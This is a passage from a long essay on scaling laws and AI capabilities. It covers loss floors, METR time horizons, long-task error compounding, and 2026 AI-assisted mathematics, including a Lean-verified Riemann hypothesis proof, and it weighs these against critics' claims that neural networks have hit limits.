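| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.806 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 | 1.750 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 |

On the new constants, the first tenfold increase in both model size (N) and data (D) lowers the loss by 0.088, and the second lowers it by only 0.039. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D operations, so each increase takes a hundred times as much compute as the last. Each one removes about 56% of the loss remaining above the floor, and the formula has no point at which improvement stops. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), when a compute budget C is split optimally between size and data, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the new constants, γ is 0.178, so halving that part of the loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

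If only the network grows, however, the loss levels off. With the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.075, and even an infinitely large network has a loss of 1.892, which is worse than that of the model with 700 billion weights and ten times the data. So the scaling law supports the saturation claim for size alone. This is why a shortage of text worries developers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further repetition helped less and less.

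The constants are given to more decimal places than their uncertainty justifies. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself, and the two estimates of E differ by 0.12, more than the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. Even the table's first row is beyond the range of models used in the fit.

### What the floor measures

E is meant to capture the unpredictability of the text. For fair coin flips, no predictor can do better than giving heads and tails 50% each, so the loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, per flip. Ordinary text is also unpredictable in many places. After "She named the baby", even a perfect predictor can only spread its probability over the likely names. But when one can work out the next token, as with the answer to a sum, a perfect predictor gives it close to 100%, so that token adds almost nothing to the lowest possible loss.

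A model at the floor would predict each token as well as the earlier text allows. For example, it would predict the last line of a proof when the earlier lines determine it. The floor limits how well anyone can guess other people's words, not what a model can do with what it has learned. A fitted E, the estimate of this floor, may also be higher than the true unpredictability of the text, because it includes any pattern that these networks would miss at every size.

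The gap between a model's loss and the floor also doesn't measure how much the model still has to learn. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045, about a two-hundredth of the gain from the table's first tenfold increase. A model could also lower its loss by predicting punctuation better without gaining any useful ability.

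### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

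Outsiders had no way to check this at the time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model after pretraining and before any further training, using a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Code is more predictable than most prose, so these losses are lower than those in the table and can't be compared with them. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models.

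These figures partly support the reports that performance is levelling off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. The larger network predicted better, as the scaling law suggests, but it disappointed people who expected another leap in ability.

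Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the flat stretch ended in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as rare confirmation from inside a company that pretraining had not levelled off. The AI researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which may affect comparisons between older and newer models.

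A scaling law with fixed constants gives a curve that flattens over time if compute grows at a steady rate. A sudden steepening therefore suggests a surge in compute, better methods or both. OpenAI attributes the steepening mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions to the research. It also notes that chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. This helps explain how OpenAI's models could improve so much between 2023 and 2025 while their loss didn't change.

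### From single steps to long tasks

Many tasks consist of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, then n steps in a row succeed with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 gives the length that a model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
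| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gain is less than one percentage point and a chart of the scores would look flat, but the model can complete tasks ten times as long. When accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate doubles that length, however low the error rate already is.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. For the length of task a model can complete to double at regular intervals, its success rate per step only has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, with each gain smaller than the last.

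The same arithmetic offers another possible explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 8% of the time with eight (255 moves) and almost never with ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore make accuracy collapse without any barrier to reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the models in Apple's test also began to write less.

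Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make errors at a constant rate over a long task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models needed no knowledge or planning of their own, since the prompt supplied both. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 99% success rate would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

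Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes once they had made some. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. Larger models did better with long error-free records, but errors in the record still lowered the accuracy of even those with more than 200 billion weights. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

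The formula overestimates how well models do when they are thrown off by their own errors, and underestimates models that notice and correct them. If a model with a 1% error rate corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. If a task includes one step that the model can never do, becoming more reliable on the others does not help it complete the task.

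Within a model family, the larger networks lasted for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. Because the task stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence against performance leveling off, but it comes from at most four sizes per family, too few for Sinha and colleagues to fit a scaling law. They also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, could add no more than six without written reasoning, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176 when they reasoned in writing first. Adding up a list is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks.

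### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of more realistic tasks, mainly in software. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may take much less or much more time.

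METR estimated in January 2026 that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, compared with an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

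METR stresses that its estimates are rough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same, so the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks METR includes. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

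Estimates also become imprecise when a model solves nearly every task in the set, because the fitted curve then crosses 50% somewhere beyond the hardest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the crossing point a long way. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November are close to the January forecast, though a comparison across different sets of tasks can't show which judgement was better.

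The November report also included tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, in which models work without external tools, but Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

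### The same models on everyday research

METR's figures are much higher than those from AI companies' internal records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' 50% horizon on this work in October was therefore around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

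*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post by the writer Ramez Naam, makes the comparison at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. Models at Google met it on tasks of about nine minutes, and those at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes after a correction for impossible or ambiguous requests. Estimates that convert general test scores into METR's horizons are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because a specialist who knows the code works much faster than a generally skilled programmer. Naam attributes much of the rest to a selection effect, because tasks that a program can score tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Progress at OpenAI between June and October was also far slower than in forecasts based on METR's trend.

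Naam makes a good case that "27 hours" does not describe what an AI model can do in an office. However, success on the longer tasks rose two- to threefold in seven months, so the data do not show performance levelling off.

They also show the limits of the step formula. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks lasting about three hours and each step is independent, they should succeed at 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's figure is 35%. The kind of task seems to matter as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. When a model does some kinds of work well and others badly, its success rate falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. Making the model slightly more reliable on each step may also not help much with the work it does badly.

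### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be falsified

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the case for scaling into two hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that the loss falls as a power of the compute used in training. This is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that no measurement could falsify this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a hoped-for ability is missing, a supporter can always say that the model is still too small.

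OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on its code reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the forecast, doesn't know what they will be. Past links between loss and ability also became clear only afterwards. For example, nobody predicted that a model with a loss of about 0.76 would start producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Some apparent leaps in performance come from how answers are scored. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that sudden gains in arithmetic disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit can look sudden if a five-digit answer scores only when every digit is right. Under that rule, a model with 50% accuracy per digit gets 3% of the answers right, one with 80% gets 33%, and one with 95% gets 77%.

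The weak hypothesis is also a little harder to test than it sounds. Because E is fitted to the data, researchers may respond to a curve that flattens earlier than expected by simply raising their estimate of the floor. For a fair test, they have to fix E before training the larger model. Critics who predict saturation likewise need to specify the measure and the level in advance. Otherwise they can move the ceiling each time a model passes it, just as supporters of scaling can keep postponing the next ability they predict. A forecast such as Cotra's, with a number and a date, avoids both problems, but it concerns the whole industry's progress, not the effect of size.

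### Separating size from other improvements

Time horizons can't isolate the effect of size, because they are measured on successive commercial models, which differ in more than size. The best-controlled evidence on size comes from experiments like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which used one training method throughout but measured loss rather than ability. Sinha and colleagues measured ability across sizes, but only on one simple task.

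Researchers can express some improvements in method as an equivalent increase in compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this for the switch from an earlier scaling law, which favoured large networks with little data, to Chinchilla's balance of network size and data. The switch was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute at the scale of GPT-2, and about four times as much at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. With this change, developers got better predictions from smaller networks trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which higher-quality text shifted the best balance back towards larger networks.

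Estimates of what caused the leading models' gains are mostly guesswork. OpenAI's flat losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggest that reinforcement learning and longer thinking produced most of its gains, but don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's models' scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily decide between the two accounts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent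 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

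## Predictions of what networks could never do, and what they have done

Comparing commercial models can't show how much their size contributed, but it can test predictions that neural networks would never do certain things. Unless such a prediction was only about particular methods, a single success refutes it, whether that success came from a larger network, better training or different software.

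### Chollet's predictions of 2017

In a 2017 post on the Keras Blog, Chollet wrote that deep learning models could not program, plan for the long term or apply the scientific method, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He said even learning to sort a list was tremendously difficult for them. His examples of what people can do and networks supposedly can't included combining familiar concepts to picture a horse wearing jeans.

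Networks could do the last of these within four years. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, including one of a radish in a tutu walking a dog.

For programming, Chollet predicted that a network couldn't learn to read a product description and produce the right codebase, even if it trained on millions of descriptions paired with the code engineers had written for them. In 2021 OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on public code. It solved 29% of the 164 short HumanEval tasks with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. Codex had learned only by predicting the next token, without reinforcement learning, and it couldn't run its code to look for mistakes. Each task needed only a few lines, so this was still far from producing a codebase.

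By late 2026 models were doing much larger jobs. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is too unreliable to replace human programmers, but Chollet had predicted that networks couldn't do such work at all.

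A good test of long-term planning came in September 2026, when dozens of Claude agents, copies of the model that work on their own and use tools, spent 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, and the agents' job was to write a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that they wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since the theorem was already known. The result is still evidence that networks can carry out a long plan,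 because such a proof requires deciding which intermediate theorems to prove and how they will fit together, and only about 800 of them went unused.

The prediction that networks could never carry out the scientific method has proved wrong for parts of research, but it is still unclear whether they can do all of it. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff chose and gave them in October 2026. A scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and the staff had done that for the agents.

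Chollet has a partial defence. The post was about "current deep learning techniques", and it suggested computer programs as a good basis for more abstract reasoning. Today's models do write and run programs when working on hard problems. However, a neural network writes those programs, which the post had ruled out. Codex also fits the 2017 description of deep learning fairly well. It was a large network trained by gradient descent on many examples, although its design, the transformer, only appeared a month after the post.

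### Freelance projects

Programs and proofs are easy to check automatically, which makes them convenient for training. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

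The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects, and unlike much office work, the projects come with a clear brief and all the necessary files. But a rise this large in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks had reached a limit on this kind of work.

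### The argument from mimicry

In 2022, when GPT-3 was the usual example of a language model, an essay put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 close to zero. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The essay was written for a contest whose organisers had estimated the chance at 20%.

The essay's main example was the programming language Python, which has an exact written grammar. Language models wrote grammatical Python without having that grammar built in, by learning patterns from existing code, which the essay called mimicry. Someone who studied only the network might wrongly conclude that Python has no exact rules. The essay argued that fluent English from a network is likewise no evidence that human language works without such rules. It expected networks to do well where a symbolic system produces plenty of examples to learn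 from, and badly where people use symbols to plan or create.

One of its examples was a notation, added in Python 3.8, that lets a programmer name a value in the middle of a condition. A model trained mostly on older code cannot determine from its training that the notation is legal, whereas a programmer can look it up in the grammar. This was a fair point about a model that could only rely on its training, but current models can also read the manual or run the line to check whether Python accepts it.

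The forecast has about 16 years left, and whether it comes true will depend partly on what people agree to call AGI. But mathematics is already a good place to test the expectation about planning and creativity. A proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how anyone found it, so it makes no sense to say that a network has only mimicked a proof if every step is correct.

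### The mathematics of 2026

According to Understanding AI, AI's results in mathematics improved very quickly during 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

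On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime, so one can estimate how many primes there are up to x by adding up 1/ln t for all t up to x. This estimate is called li(x). For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards,

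|π(x) − li(x)| < √x·ln x / (8π)

On the left, π(x) is the number of primes up to x, while the π on the right is the usual constant, 3.14159.... When x is a million, the bound is about 550.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from the negative even integers, have a real part of exactly ½. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts stay below some fixed number σ less than 1, which limits the error in the estimate to roughly x^σ. OpenAI announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

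### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reprints the statement in full.

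The statement gives four grounds for this confidence. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formulation of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib. Lean checks only that the code proves the theorem stated at the top of the file, so a person has to make sure it is the right theorem. Finally, several proof checkers in different programming languages had accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

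*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code didn't contain a hidden assumption.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In a note that Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes at length, Alpöge describes how he and Claude worked together. He started with a simplified problem in which two very different ideas could be combined, one of them already new and surprising. He then steered the work towards a setting where something similar might prove the Riemann hypothesis. From that point, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him, and dozens of its contributions left him in awe.

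He gave one example. The proof is related to a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1970 for a version of the hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 1)² has a double zero at 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 50-fold zero at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

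Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift has some of the effect of a repeated zero. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

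Alpöge also conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

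The human contribution was clearly large. Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton and a prize for young researchers. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he said after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Someone without that background might have made no progress with the same model. But Claude did more than write up his proof, since by his own account he couldn't yet explain all of it.

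### Familiar and new ideas

If networks can only blend what they have seen, their proofs should contain only familiar ideas. OpenAI's model wrote a 199-page explanation of its quasi-Riemann proof, and researchers who studied it recognized many of the ideas. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory and how much was existing technique.

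The length of the code is a poor guide to how much of it is new. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of them from well-established theories that Lean's library didn't yet contain. Alpöge had said that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and apologised. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, produced with Claude.

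Even the short version isn't easy to understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians will need to finish that kind of work before they can say which ideas are new.

The answer matters less for the learning claim than one might expect, because Claude couldn't have retrieved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data when nobody had published one. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a proof without AI for almost 12 years, but he released his unfinished draft only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and it takes a completely different approach. Even if every ingredient of Claude's proof turns out to be familiar, someone had to find the right ones and fit them together, which generations of specialists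 had failed to do. If this is recombination, so is much of what human mathematicians do. Chollet said in March 2026 that models were very poor at recombining what they know, but seven months later Keating described a model doing so in the quasi-Riemann proof.

The two proofs have different weaknesses as evidence. Some of the originality in the Riemann proof may be Alpöge's, since he chose the approach. OpenAI credited its model with the quasi-Riemann proof, but that proof used more familiar ideas.

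Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled so soon. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the announcement, and forecasts on the site Metaculus still pointed to 2035 a week before it. Claude had put the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day period. These forecasters were wrong about the date, but they hadn't said that AI would never do it. Their forecasts also help answer the objection that companies announce whichever problems happen to be easy for AI, since people had said for many years that solving this problem would be a sign of very capable AI.

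### Whether the network deserves the credit

A critic can reply that none of these results came from just making a network larger. Today's models are also trained with reinforcement learning, reason at great length in writing, and can use tools, including proof checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker is a completely different kind of software from a language model, because it applies logical rules literally rather than relying on statistics. These systems also do best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. These points are all true, but they support some versions of the "filter" claim much more than others.

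A critic who credits Lean's checker with the discovery can't also argue that a network can't discover anything because it only does arithmetic. The checker runs on ordinary computer chips, as does the software that connects it to the model, so the combined system also does only arithmetic. Yet it found steps in a proof that a leading mathematician hadn't foreseen.

The representation claim still holds for a single forward pass. Nobody suggests that a model could write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without intermediate steps. But developers now routinely let models write such steps, so this limit has little effect on what models can do in practice.

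The learning claim depends on whether the network or the checker did the difficult part. Lean accepts any valid step, including a useless one. If there were ten valid steps at each point in a proof and only one led towards the goal, a 50-step proof would be one of 10^50 possible routes, and Lean would accept every step on all of them. Real proofs are less tidy, and there is usually more than one way to reach the goal, but something other than the checker still has to choose a promising route. In these systems the network does this, sometimes with guidance from a person.

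Two groups tried to shorten the Riemann proof. Volunteers used automatic tools to remove all the code that the final theorems didn't depend on. This shortened the proof by only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau's group shortened it by more than 99%. Both groups had the proof checker Lean, but Sernau's also had Claude, which wrote all the code for the new version while people mainly gave directions and advice. Claude merged steps that had been in separate files and replaced some parts with different arguments. The groups had unequal resources, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a proof checker and simple automation were not enough to make the larger cut.

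The reply does support a narrower claim, that training a network to imitate existing text isn't enough for results like these. Codex learned to write short programs that way, but no model with only that training has proved anything comparable to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The reply also supports the saturation claim if one counts only network size and training text, since OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while their prediction error hardly changed. Both claims are reasonable, but they are about how to train and use networks, and neither settles what a network can do after better training.

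Models do best on tasks whose results can be checked. Understanding AI raises the possibility that they will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The divide may not be so sharp, because scores have also risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, where people rather than programs judge the projects. Those scores are still far below the scores on many mathematical tests.

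### What experts doubt

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling is enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent all researchers. They also answered well before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

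This figure gives only limited support to the claim that networks only filter numbers, because the question was about the approaches of the time and the claim covers every network and every way of training one. The respondents were also considering AGI, which is a far more demanding standard than doing more than filtering. Someone who thinks that a network can reason well about mathematics, but can't learn a new job as quickly as a person, could consistently answer "very unlikely". If a new training method led to AGI with networks of the same basic kind, the majority would have been right, but the claim that networks only filter numbers would be false.

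Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing "world models" that learn from video and other sensor data to predict what happens in the physical world. These are also neural networks, so his objection is to what current networks learn from and have to predict, not to neural networks in general.

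In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He still expected AI that learns as well as people within about 5 to 20 years.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to the critics. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he wants to combine networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. In July 2025 he argued that the success of models that can run code had vindicated this approach. By that reasoning, the Riemann proof would also count as a success for a combined system, since Lean is symbolic. But Marcus is arguing about what to add to networks, and in his approach they still do an essential part of the work.

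Melanie Mitchell's criticism in 2026 was mainly about measurement, and it applies to good scores as much as to poor ones. It is a weaker objection to a proof that anyone can check than to an exam whose questions may have appeared in the training data.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, rejects the "filter" argument. In a 2024 essay he coined the word "justaism" for the habit of dismissing a language model as "just a" next-token predictor or function approximator without asking whether people are also "just a" collection of neurons.
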